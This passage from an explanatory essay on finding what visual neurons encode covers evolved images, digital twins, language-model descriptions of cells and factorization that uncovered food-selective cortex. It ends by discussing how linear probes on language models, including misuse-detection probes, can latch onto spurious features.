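and rescales the result so that a² + b² = 1. The gradient, ∇r, lists how fast the response rises with each property. The first three steps raise the response to 8.5, 9.7 and 9.9, and the maximum is 10. Nobody had to guess that the cell needs both properties.

But the search has to start with a stimulus that the cell responds to. If a and b are both negative, the cell is silent and a small change in either doesn't alter its response, so a search that starts there makes no progress.

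Researchers cannot calculate the gradient for a real cell, so they can either search by trial and error or fit a network to the cell's responses and calculate the gradient in the network.

### Evolving images from a cell's responses

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used trial and error in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex. Their images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. It had learned to do this from more than a million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A genetic algorithm, which imitates selection and mutation, then worked on the lists of numbers:

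1. Generate 40 images, beginning with random grey textures.
2. Show each image for a tenth of a second while the monkey looks at a fixed point, and count the spikes that follow.
3. Keep the ten lists that produced the strongest responses, and make 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the more successful lists.
4. Generate the next 40 images and repeat, for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

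Ponce and colleagues also showed ordinary reference images throughout, mostly photographs, to check whether the cell was simply becoming more or less responsive.

They ran 46 experiments on single cells or small clusters in six monkeys. In 45 of them, responses to the generated images rose significantly. The average rise was between 25 and 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, while responses to the reference images stayed level or fell slightly. In 25 experiments, the strongest response to a generated image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference image, and in 24 of those the response to the generated image was stronger.

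The evolved images drew clearly stronger responses in about half of the experiments, but they were compared with at most 2,550 reference images. A larger collection might have contained stronger stimuli. But when Ponce and colleagues tried the method on units in an artificial network, most of the evolved images activated the units more strongly than any of more than 1.4 million photographs.

Some of the evolved images were recognisable. For one cell, three separate runs each produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish area with dark spots. Among photographs, that cell responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos. Another cell's image resembled a member of staff in a protective mask and gown, whom the monkey saw every day. In this case, photographs of the real person drew a slightly stronger response than the evolved image, by four spikes per second. Other images were not recognisable. Victor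 describes such pictures as having naturalistic features that are "not nameable", so an experimenter could not have put them on a list.

As a check, Ponce and colleagues evolved images for V1 sites in a seventh monkey. The orientations in the images matched the preferences they had measured with gratings fairly well. The average correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the data.

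The generator still limits what such a search can find. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the generator learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of an object-recognition network. It can combine contours, spots, colours and textures in a vast number of ways, but it probably favours features that the recognition network also uses. Ponce and colleagues also doubted whether a cell has one best stimulus, since repeated runs on the same cell gave similar but not identical pictures.

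### Searching in a model of the cell

A genetic algorithm needs recordings from the animal throughout the search. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, instead ran the search on a digital twin of mouse V1. On the first day they showed an awake mouse 5,000 photographs while imaging more than 2,000 cells. Overnight they trained a network to predict each cell's response from the photograph, eye position, pupil size and whether the mouse was running. Then they started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise a cell's predicted response. Over the following days they found the same cells again and recorded their responses to the finished images.

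They did this for 150 cells in each of five mice. The textbook expectation for V1 was a Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. Instead the images contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular speckle. Walker and colleagues then compared each cell's real response to its image with its responses to four alternatives, each of which they had also tailored to the cell:

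| Alternative image | Cells tested | Responded more to the twin's image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern from a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch of a photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph in full | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

This is strong evidence that the Gabor pattern is not the best stimulus for these cells, because it comes from new recordings and not just from the twin. But the 150 cells were less than a tenth of those recorded in each mouse. The other cells may differ, because Walker and colleagues chose cells that responded reliably and that their models could predict reasonably well.

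The linear model in the first row is the network without its nonlinear steps, fitted to the same recordings. Many of its patterns looked like ordinary Gabors, the patterns textbooks describe, while the full network produced corners and checkerboards for the same cells and photographs. Rust and Movshon had warned that analyses of natural images always assume some model, and here the choice of model changed what the cells seemed to prefer.

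A cell's best image can also be a poor summary of its tuning. Walker and colleagues used the images as linear filters, predicting a cell's response to a photograph from how closely the photograph matched the cell's image. These predictions were worse than those from the linear model's patterns. Ponce and colleagues had more success comparing images by the activations they produced in a recognition network. Photographs that were close to a cell's evolved image by this measure evoked stronger responses from the cell than distant ones.

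Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published a study in *Science* on 2 May 2019, the same day as Ponce and colleagues' paper. They used networks trained on more than a million labelled images to design stimuli for V4. According to Victor, the resulting pictures drove V4 activity beyond the range that natural images produce, which makes them a severe test of a model because it has to predict responses outside that range. Victor also cites later findings of substantial differences between real V4 cells and the models.

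A model can help drive a cell without showing what the cell encodes. One of the researchers told Neuroscience News, in *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". That is true for controlling activity, but a twin that predicts a cell accurately is also a network, and somebody has to interpret it to learn what the cell encodes.

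Digital twins have also led researchers to unexpected cells. In March 2026, Bernstein Network's *How mice see* reported the discovery of cells in mouse visual cortex that respond to more than edges. Researchers in Göttingen had predicted these cells using digital twins. The cells have two-part receptive fields, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, and experiments on live mice at Stanford confirmed the predictions.

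### Cells that some images suppress

All these searches looked for the strongest response. A cell that is almost silent by default can hardly fire less, but many cells fire steadily even when the screen is grey, so an image can also lower their firing. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) searched for both the images that raise a neuron's firing most and the images that lower it most.

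They recorded from 453 V1 and 394 V4 neurons while monkeys looked at thousands of photographs, and built usably accurate twins for 443 of the V1 neurons and 205 of the V4 neurons. They then ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins, and also generated images that raised or lowered each neuron's predicted response as far as possible. All the images had the same overall contrast within the receptive field, so a weak response could not be due just to low contrast.

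In macaque V1, the most exciting images were oriented edges and gratings. This agrees with the older account of monkey V1, even though the search could have found other patterns. The corners and checkerboards that Walker and colleagues found may therefore be peculiar to mice. In V4, the images contained curved contours, textures and combinations of colours, along with less familiar patterns such as eye-like shapes and branching structures.

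About 70% of the V1 cells and 80% of the V4 cells had graded responses instead of firing strongly to only a few images. For these cells, the images that produced the weakest responses resembled one another about as much as the most exciting images did. A V4 cell might prefer a certain curved contour and fall below its resting rate when shown a certain texture. In a simulated complex cell, by contrast, many unrelated images produced equally weak responses. Karantzas and colleagues saw no consistent relation between what excites a cell and what suppresses it, so an experimenter could not have predicted the suppressing image from the preferred one. They found the same selectivity for both exciting and suppressing images in three areas of the mouse visual cortex.

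To see how much of a cell's behaviour these two extremes explain, Karantzas and colleagues scored 200,000 rendered images by their similarity to a V4 cell's most and least exciting images. They then fitted the predicted response as

r = c + m · (similarity to most exciting image) + n · (similarity to least exciting image)

For cells with graded responses, this explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when two random images replaced the extremes. Both extremes contributed. Biological noise can't account for the remaining three-quarters or so, because the responses came from the twin. Some of it may come from the similarity measure, which was based on human judgements, and some must reflect tuning that two images and a straight line can't capture.

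The evidence for suppression is also less direct than the evidence for excitation. Other researchers had shown live animals exciting images designed with a twin and recorded strong responses, but hardly anyone had done this with suppressing images. Karantzas and colleagues relied on test photographs that the monkeys had already seen. For cells with graded responses, the photograph that the twin ranked lowest tended to reduce firing below the resting rate. A second twin with a different design gave similar results for the V4 images, but it was trained on the same recordings, so gaps in those recordings could affect both twins.

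A referee of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* asked whether such models would do even worse beyond V4, given how much their accuracy fell between V1 and V4. The question matters because experimenters have the least idea what to look for in those later areas.

### Describing a cell in words

To interpret the images that most excite V1 and V4 cells, Lad and colleagues had a language model describe the cells in words, as other researchers had already done for units in artificial networks. They worked with twins built from the same recordings. The model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a long caption for each of a cell's 15 most exciting photographs, then wrote one paragraph on what the captions had in common. They used captions because such models compare texts more reliably than they compare many pictures. They described suppressing images only for cells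 with graded responses.

To check a description with generated pictures, they had the model write 15 varied prompts for the image generator. They rotated, shifted and resized each picture to find the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest if the description was of images that suppress the cell. They counted a cell as a success if its best picture passed a threshold set by the 1.2 million photographs.

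| Cells | Threshold | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting (205) | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting (438) | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppressing (166) | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| | Bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, suppressing (343) | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| | Bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

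The gap between the last two columns is probably wider than it should be. If someone draws 15 photographs at random, the chance that at least one is in a cell's top 5% is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

The random photographs reached that level for only 8.8% of V4 cells, so this figure can't be a best-of-15 score, and the two columns do not seem to count success in the same way. The top 1% is a safer comparison. The best of 15 random photographs would reach it for about 14% of cells, or more if each photograph could also be rotated and shifted. The pictures made from descriptions reached it for 84.4% of cells, so the descriptions almost certainly contain information about what drives the cells.

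It is less clear how much of that information is specific to each cell. Karantzas and colleagues found that an image that strongly excites one cell tends to excite many others in the same area, so images made from a neighbouring cell's description might also beat random photographs. Swapping descriptions between cells would show how much the details matter. In V1, a description that gave the wrong angle for an edge could still pass, because Lad and colleagues tried every rotation of the image.

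Some evidence suggests that the descriptions distinguish between cells. Lad and colleagues measured how similar each pair of cells was in its descriptions and in its predicted responses. The two measures had a correlation of 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, far above chance but modest.

Images that fit a description can also drive a cell without being the only images that do. Suppose a cell fires at 20 spikes per second for any picture of an eye and at 19 for any picture of a forked branch. If the collection contains at least 15 pictures of eyes, the 15 most exciting photographs will all show eyes. The model will describe an eye, the generator will draw eyes, and the cell will pass the test, but the procedure won't reveal that the cell also responds to branches.

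Real cells may well be like this. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning, and gives the example of a cell that might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Lad and colleagues' test could miss this, because each description summarises 15 photographs, while the top 5% of 1.2 million contains 60,000. A picture passes if it matches the weakest of those 60,000, even if the description fits few of the others. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching this range is easier than matching the original 15.

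The accuracy of the twins also matters, because the responses in the table are predictions, not new recordings. Lad and colleagues kept a cell only if its twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the cell's average responses to test images. A twin with a correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variance, so some of the twins could have been quite inaccurate. Only 205 of the 394 recorded V4 cells met this threshold, so the 96.1% is 197 cells, or half of those recorded.

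The models' outputs may also agree for reasons unrelated to the brain. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin was built on a network trained to classify ImageNet images, and the training data of the language model and the image generator overlap heavily with ImageNet. A feature common in ImageNet is likely to be easy for these models to caption, draw and detect. This cannot explain the whole result, because random photographs did much worse when passed through the same twin. But Lad and colleagues accept that their success rates may not hold for other images, such as scientific images or art, and recommend repeating the work with twins trained on different data.

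The weak result for suppression in V1 may be due to the difficulty of putting fine detail into words. Lad and colleagues also suggest that many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 cell, too many for a single paragraph to cover. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Lad and colleagues treat V1 as a test with a known answer. They say their method rediscovered orientation, the fineness of patterns and the contrast between light and dark "without any injected prior knowledge about visual neuroscience". Their instructions to the language model weaken this claim for orientation and contrast, because they told it to report the exciting feature's size, position, orientation and colours, and whether it was consistently lighter or darker than the background. The instructions did not mention the fineness of patterns by name, so its appearance in the descriptions is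 better evidence for the claim.

The instructions also contained a sample answer about a dark object on a pale background. Lad and colleagues had refined the wording of the instructions on a small group of V4 cells, but they did not test how different wording would change the descriptions. Repeating the test on the V1 cells with instructions that don't mention orientation would show whether the model still finds it.

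## Sorting brain responses without categories chosen in advance

Lad and colleagues told their language model which properties to describe. Khosla and Kanwisher's analysis at MIT used an algorithm that had no such guidance. Its only input was a table of numbers with a row for each photograph and a column for each voxel, and no information about what the photographs showed. The analysis found an unexpected selectivity for food. Food is a useful case because researchers had looked for a food region before and decided there wasn't one, and because several groups have tested the finding since.

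### How factorization separates mixed signals

If two groups of neurons with different preferences share a voxel, the scanner records only their combined response. Non-negative matrix factorization, which Jonas and Kording also tried on their chip, can sometimes separate the two. Suppose a scan produced these responses, in arbitrary units:

| Photograph | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C |
|---|---|---|---|
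| Portrait | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Pizza | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Man eating pizza | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Apple | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Voxel B responds equally to the portrait and the pizza, so an experimenter who compared faces with food there would find no preference. The algorithm instead looks for a few response profiles that all the voxels share, and for the weight of each profile in each voxel:

D ≈ R W

D is the table, R holds the profiles and W holds the weights. No number in R or W may be negative. A simple version starts with random numbers, adjusts the profiles to improve the fit, then adjusts the weights, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Two profiles are enough to reproduce this table exactly:

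| Photograph | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 4 | 0 |
| Pizza | 0 | 4 |
| Man eating pizza | 3 | 3 |
| Apple | 0 | 2 |

Voxel A has weights of 2 and 0 on the two profiles, voxel B has 1 and 1, and voxel C has 1 and 2. Someone looking at the photographs would call the first profile "faces" and the second "food", although no voxel responds to food alone.

But another solution also reproduces the table exactly. If we add half of profile 1 to profile 2, profile 2 becomes 2, 4, 4.5 and 2, and the weights become (2, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2). The second group of neurons now responds to portraits half as strongly as to pizza. If the scan had included a voxel that contained only food neurons, this solution would need a negative weight there, and the algorithm would reject it. Without such a voxel, we can't tell from the data which solution is correct.

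Researchers therefore build in a preference for certain answers. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, used a Bayesian version of the method, which assumes that small profile values and weights are more likely than large ones and so pushes many of them towards zero. The assumption is reasonable if the brain contains groups of neurons that respond to only a few things, but it also biases the method towards finding such groups. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, tested several methods on simulated data and found that the Bayesian version recovered the hidden profiles best. However, they had built the simulation from profiles with many values near zero, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work if the brain were organised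 differently.

Real tables are far larger. One person's responses to 10,000 photographs in 8,000 voxels make 80 million numbers. The algorithm has to approximate them with 20 profiles and their weights, which total 360,000 numbers. It can do this well only if many voxels share the same patterns.

### A category that researchers had ruled out

In 1999 Paul Downing and Kanwisher compared the brain's responses to food textures and to similar-looking textures of other things. The food textures did not produce a higher response, so Downing and Kanwisher concluded that the visual cortex is not selective for food. In *Domain specificity in visual cortex* (2006), Downing, Chan and colleagues scanned 12 people as they viewed scenes and 19 categories of objects, the broadest survey of its kind at the time. They confirmed the regions for faces, places and bodies but found none for food.

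Other researchers did report responses to pictures of food, but they disagreed about where in the brain the responses occurred. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 17 experiments, only 41% of which contributed to the main clusters of food responses. Researchers had usually attributed such responses to attention or appetite.

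Khosla and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. They analysed the ventral visual pathway, the series of areas along the underside of the brain that helps us recognise objects. They factorized each person's table separately into components, each made up of a profile and its weights. A statistical score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra components was best at about 20 components per person.

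Khosla and colleagues then checked which components recurred, using the photographs that everyone had seen. Five were similar across people, with a median correlation above 0.5. To name these components, the researchers looked at the 25 photographs that drove each one most in each person. Four responded to scenes, faces, text and bodies, respectively. The fifth responded to food, mostly prepared food such as pizza, but also broccoli, carrots and bananas. People's ratings of how prominent each category was in the photographs matched these names.

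Khosla and colleagues first analysed only four of the eight people. They then publicly registered their methods and hypotheses and ran the same analysis on the other four, and the same five components appeared. The components from the first group explained about half of the repeatable variance in the second group's reliable voxels, which made up 46% of the voxels in the pathway. The researchers did not interpret the roughly 15 other components in each person, which varied more between people.

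These results largely settle Kanwisher's doubt about the regions that researchers had found by looking for them. The algorithm had no list of categories, and the eight people saw mostly different photographs, yet the four known selectivities emerged. Vul and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 by clustering similar responses. They analysed responses to single images instead of categories, and did not require the voxels in a group to be neighbours or to lie in the same place in different people. Selectivities for faces, places and bodies were still dominant. The older hypothesis-driven work was right about these selectivities but couldn't show how prominent they were.

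### Was it really food?

Food photographs tend to have warm, saturated colours, round shapes and rich textures, any of which might have driven the new component. Khosla and colleagues measured such properties in each photograph and calculated partial correlations, which show how closely two things are related once a third has been taken into account. If x is the component's response, y is the prominence of food and z is the warmth of the colours, the partial correlation for food is

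[r(x,y) − r(x,z) · r(y,z)] / √[(1 − r(x,z)²) · (1 − r(y,z)²)]

Suppose that the response correlates 0.6 with food and 0.3 with warmth, and that food and warmth correlate 0.3 with each other. Controlling for warmth, the partial correlation between food and the response is 0.51 / 0.91 = 0.56, only slightly below the original 0.6. Controlling for food, the partial correlation between warmth and the response is 0.12 / 0.76 = 0.16, about half the original 0.3. Khosla and colleagues found similar values in their data. Food had a partial correlation of 0.58 with the response after they controlled for all the visual properties together, and a measure of colour warmth had one of 0.16 after they controlled for food.

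A partial correlation can only control for measured properties, so Khosla and colleagues also used an image-recognition network to find pairs of photographs, one with food and one without, that produced similar activations in the network. In every person, the component responded more to the food photograph. It also responded more to cool-coloured food than to warm-coloured things that weren't food.

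Another worry was that any category with enough photographs in the collection might get its own component. To test this, Khosla and colleagues picked equal numbers of photographs from nine categories: faces, food, aeroplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks and motorcycles. They chose varied pictures of food, which should have made a food component harder to find. When they repeated the factorization, they found strongly selective components only for faces and food. They also found a food component in a separate set of scans, BOLD5000, but not in other visual areas of the original participants.

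Finally, they trained a network to predict the food component's response to any image. Its predictions for new photographs correlated with the real responses at 0.83. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the network, and the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses all contained food. The same was true when they removed the colour from the photographs.

Khosla and colleagues also tested the textures from 1999, and this time the food textures had the higher predicted response. They think the original experiment failed because food neurons share voxels with other neurons. The component's response had a correlation of 0.53 with the prominence of food, compared with 0.41 for the average response of the voxels with the highest weights on that component. Separating the signals made no such difference for faces. This explanation is plausible, but they used a network to predict the response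 to the textures and did not measure it in a new scan.

### Two more analyses of the same scans

Two other groups found food selectivity in the Natural Scenes Dataset at about the same time. Jain and colleagues labelled 1,000 photographs by hand for setting, contents and how close the objects appeared. They then looked for voxels that responded more to food than to anything else, and found two strips, one on either side of the best-known face region. The strips remained when they left out photographs of things within reach, so the area was not simply responding to nearby objects.

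In *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2023) searched for voxels that responded to saturated colour, not food, and found two streams in roughly the same places. The photographs that activated these voxels most showed bananas, doughnuts and pizzas, but also clocks and stop signs. They compared six explanations, including food, saturation, warmth and the presence of circular objects. Food was the best predictor in all eight people, and saturation and warmth had smaller effects of their own. Together, the six explained only 11 to 15% of the variance in each region's average response.

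The three groups reached the same answer from very different starting points, which is reassuring, but they all used responses from the same eight brains to the same collection of photographs. Any peculiarity of the photographs could have affected all three results.

Neither of these groups had to separate mixed signals to find the response to food, so mixing within voxels can't be the only reason that earlier researchers missed it. Jain and colleagues suggest that averaging across people was part of the reason. The food region is always next to the face region, but its exact position varies enough between people that it blurs when researchers line up several brains and average them.

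### Food without a table

Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, tested the component in six new people. They used 50 of the original photographs to estimate each person's weights, then measured the component's response to other images. It again responded more to food in ordinary photographs, whether or not these were in colour. The preference was smaller in pictures of tabletops and similar spaces within reach, and they found none when food and other objects were cut out and placed on a white background.

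With only six people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the preference clearly shrank as the surroundings disappeared. Fang and colleagues concluded that the component is not broadly selective for food and may depend on context. The original controls were unlikely to show this because they mostly used photographs of food in its usual surroundings. A plate of food usually appears with a table, cutlery and other dishes, and a factorization can't separate things that always occur together in its data.

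Jain and colleagues had obtained a seemingly opposite result. They scanned people viewing greyscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds and found food-selective regions in every person. They took this as direct evidence that neither colour nor context was the main cause of the response. But they used these pictures to locate the regions, so they would find any voxels that prefer isolated food. Fang and colleagues located the component with ordinary photographs, then tested whether it also prefers isolated food. Both results could be right if the brain contains more than one group of food neurons.

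Recordings from monkeys support this possibility. Bao and Gong (2025), in *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, scanned four macaques and found three food regions, then recorded from single neurons in the middle region. Some food neurons responded more to food in realistic photographs, while others, closer to the surface of the cortex, responded more to cut-out food. A voxel that covered both depths would mix the two types. Bao and Gong also compared the neurons' responses with human scans for the same images, and the human voxels that matched best overlapped with the human food areas. This makes the macaque region a promising model of the human one, but it doesn't show that people have the same two types of neuron.

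### Food, tools and calories

In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024) note that some earlier experiments defined a food region as one that responds more to food than to tools, which excludes any area that responds equally to both. They showed 20 people greyscale pictures of 48 objects without backgrounds: foods that people eat with their hands, three kinds of tool, other objects that people handle, and animals. The responses to the foods and tools were similar in location, strength and pattern. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the visual cortex may be responding to what people do with food, in which case food would not be a category of its own.

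This account doesn't easily explain the component that Fang and colleagues tested, since an apple on a white background is as graspable as one in a kitchen. In *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) found two clusters of food responses, which could reconcile the results. One lies between the face and scene regions and was affected by the picture's clutter and, to a lesser extent, its colour. The other is further to the side, was not affected by clutter or colour, and partly overlaps with the areas that respond to tools and other objects people handle. The importance of context and the similarity to tools may therefore be properties of different parts of the cortex that are both labelled "food".

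The response may also depend on what a person is used to eating. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Species and Cross-Modality Studies of Food-Specific Brain Regions*, showed people Chinese foods, such as steamed buns, and Western foods, such as pizza. The Chinese foods, which were more typical of the participants' diet, produced the stronger response. The researchers also found an area in macaques that responded most strongly to fruit. They attribute these differences to visual experience, although the Chinese and Western foods may have differed in other ways.

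In September 2026, Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues wrote in *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* that the basis of food selectivity "remains debated". They scanned 25 women viewing 96 pictures of food to study what distinguishes one food from another in the brain. The patterns of response partly followed how many calories the women thought each food contained, even after controlling for the foods' appearance. But this relationship disappeared when the researchers also controlled for how healthy the foods seemed. The women's judgements of calories and health were so closely related that the experiment could not separate them. Lescroart and colleagues had the same problem earlier with distance, sky and buildings.

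Few researchers now doubt that parts of the visual cortex respond more to many pictures of food than to pictures of other things, but they dispute whether these parts mainly encode food. The factorization found a pattern that decades of hypothesis-driven work had missed, but only experiments with chosen stimuli showed where the name "food" fits it badly.

### Music, speech and song

The approach came from research on hearing. In *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015) broke down the brain's responses to 165 everyday sounds into six components. These explained more than 80% of the variance not due to noise, according to *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*. One component responded strongly to speech and another to music, and standard acoustic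 properties could not explain either. Single voxels showed only a weak preference for music, so an analysis that did not separate the signals would probably have missed the music component.

Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) later tested these components in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, using electrodes inside people's skulls, which pick up activity from much smaller areas than a whole-brain scan does. They again found separate responses to music and speech. Khosla and colleagues note that some individual electrodes were clearly selective for music, which shows that the music component was not just a product of the algorithm.

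The electrodes also revealed a response to singing that neither instrumental music nor speech produced. The original six components had not included one for song. A method that doesn't start from a list of categories can still miss real ones, especially when it summarises thousands of voxels with a handful of profiles.

### What the researchers still choose

Researchers still choose the photographs, and a different collection can change which selectivities they find. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) analysed scans of three people who had viewed pictures from hundreds of object categories. They confirmed the selectivities for faces, bodies and scenes, and found some that nobody had reported before.

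Researchers also choose which brain regions to study. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) acknowledges that prior knowledge biased its selection of regions. A further analysis that did not select regions this way still found only a limited set of categories, which suggests that the choice of regions matters less than one might fear.

Requiring values to be non-negative is another choice. Khosla and colleagues first tried the method from the study of music and speech, which allows negative values. The resulting components mixed positive and negative responses, which they thought made little biological sense, so they switched to non-negative factorization. To use it, they had to shift each voxel's responses so that the lowest became zero. But neurons in V4 often fire below their resting rate for particular images. After such a shift, a group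 of neurons suppressed by faces would look like a group excited by everything except faces.

Researchers must also decide how many components to look for. If they looked for only one in the made-up table above, it would combine faces and food. Marvi and colleagues used 20 for every person and brain area, and report similar results with anything from 10 to 30. This is reassuring, but they kept only components that were consistent across people, so they would have discarded a pattern that differs from one person to the next, however many components the algorithm produced.

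Naming the components may be the least certain step. Marvi and colleagues applied the method to three visual pathways in four people and again found a food component in the ventral pathway. They named each component after looking at the photographs that drove it most, then asked people to rate every photograph for the named property. Squaring the correlation between ratings and responses gives the share of the variance that the name accounts for:

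| Pathway | Name | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral | Faces | 0.80 | 64% |
| | Bodies | 0.70 | 48% |
| | Scenes | 0.63 | 40% |
| | Food | 0.60 | 36% |
| | Text | 0.44 | 19% |
| Lateral | Implied motion | 0.66 | 44% |
| | Group interactions | 0.45 | 21% |
| | Hand actions | 0.45 | 20% |
| | Spaces within reach | 0.31 | 10% |
| | Scenes | 0.30 | 9% |
| Dorsal | Implied motion | 0.43 | 18% |
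| | Scenes | 0.39 | 15% |

"Spaces within reach" describes its component much less well than "faces" describes its own. A low figure doesn't prove that a name is wrong, because the ratings are rough and a component may not respond in proportion to them. But Marvi and colleagues list the dorsal components as scenes and implied motion in one place and as scenes and group interactions in another. This may be a slip, but it would be less likely if the component clearly responded to one thing.

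The form of the answer also depends on the method. Factorization with a preference for values near zero tends to produce a short list of selective components, which are easy to describe as categories. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) instead derived dimensions from a large set of people's judgements of how similar objects are, then mapped them onto the brain. The dimensions captured the known selectivities for categories, but also many new selectivities, spread broadly across the visual cortex. Contier and colleagues argue that a category-based framework is too limited, since people use vision for many purposes besides categorising objects.

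## Chosen concepts and chosen data in artificial networks

Khosla and Kanwisher's scans were noisy, and every voxel mixed signals from many neurons. Researchers studying an artificial network can record each activation exactly, for as many inputs as they like. The choice of stimuli still affects what they find, in both image classifiers and language models, which suggests that poor measurement is not the only reason it affects findings about brains. The same unit can appear to detect pool tables with one set of photographs and horses with another, and a probe for harmful requests can turn out to detect their phrasing.

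### How a probe can learn the wrong property

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini language models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how they train them. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. Once the researcher has labelled the texts and recorded their activations, training a linear probe takes four steps:

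1. Average the activations of all the tokens in a text to get h, and calculate p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
2. Compare p with the text's label ℓ, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not, using the cross-entropy loss, −[ℓ · log p + (1 − ℓ) · log(1 − p)]. This is close to zero when p is close to the label, and large when the probe is confidently wrong.
3. Adjust w and b slightly to reduce the total loss over all the texts, and repeat. Kramár and colleagues do this 1,000 times.
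4. Choose a threshold for p, such as 0.5, above which the probe reports the concept.

In the simplest version of step 3, each text changes the weights by an amount proportional to (ℓ − p) · h. If all the weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for every text. If the two groups also have equal numbers of texts, the first adjustment points from the average activations of the texts without the concept towards those of the texts with it. This calculation doesn't refer to the concept itself, so the probe will use any difference between the two groups in the activations.

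Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a network represents sarcasm, and collects 100 sarcastic texts and 100 sincere ones. The network does not encode sarcasm at all. It has one unit whose activation is 1 if the text contains an exclamation mark and 0 if it doesn't. In this collection, people used exclamation marks mostly when they were being sarcastic:

| | Sarcastic texts | Sincere texts |
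|---|---|---|
| With an exclamation mark | 90 | 10 |
| Without one | 10 | 90 |

Training ends with w = 4.39 and b = −2.20, which gives p = 0.9 for texts with an exclamation mark and p = 0.1 for the rest. The "sarcasm probe" classifies 180 of the 200 texts correctly (90%). It will also score about 90% on new texts from the same source, so the usual check will not reveal the mistake.

Now suppose the researcher balances the collection so that 50 texts in each group have an exclamation mark. The same probe is then right about 50 sarcastic texts and 50 sincere ones, which is 50%, no better than guessing. Retraining it won't help, because the unit's average activation is now the same in both groups. In the earlier example of photographs, the ignored property also looked important because of a correlation in the collection.

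*Pareto Probing* (2020) explains that a complex probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network, so researchers usually prefer simple probes. Hewitt and Liang also proposed, in 2019, subtracting the probe's accuracy on a control version of the task with meaningless labels. Neither precaution would catch the sarcasm mistake. The probe is already as simple as possible, and it would score about 50% on random labels, leaving a difference of 40 points that would seem to validate the probe.

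### A fixed list of concepts, or the user's own examples

Two older methods for image classifiers show how the researcher's choices limit the possible answers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for labelling individual units automatically. The researchers combined several image collections into one, called Broden, in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels show which pixels the concept covers. Bau and colleagues compared their procedure to the way neuroscientists study neurons.

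Each unit they studied produces a map of where in a picture it is active. Bau and colleagues marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% for the whole collection, then measured how well these places matched the pixels labelled with each concept:

score = pixels in both / pixels in either

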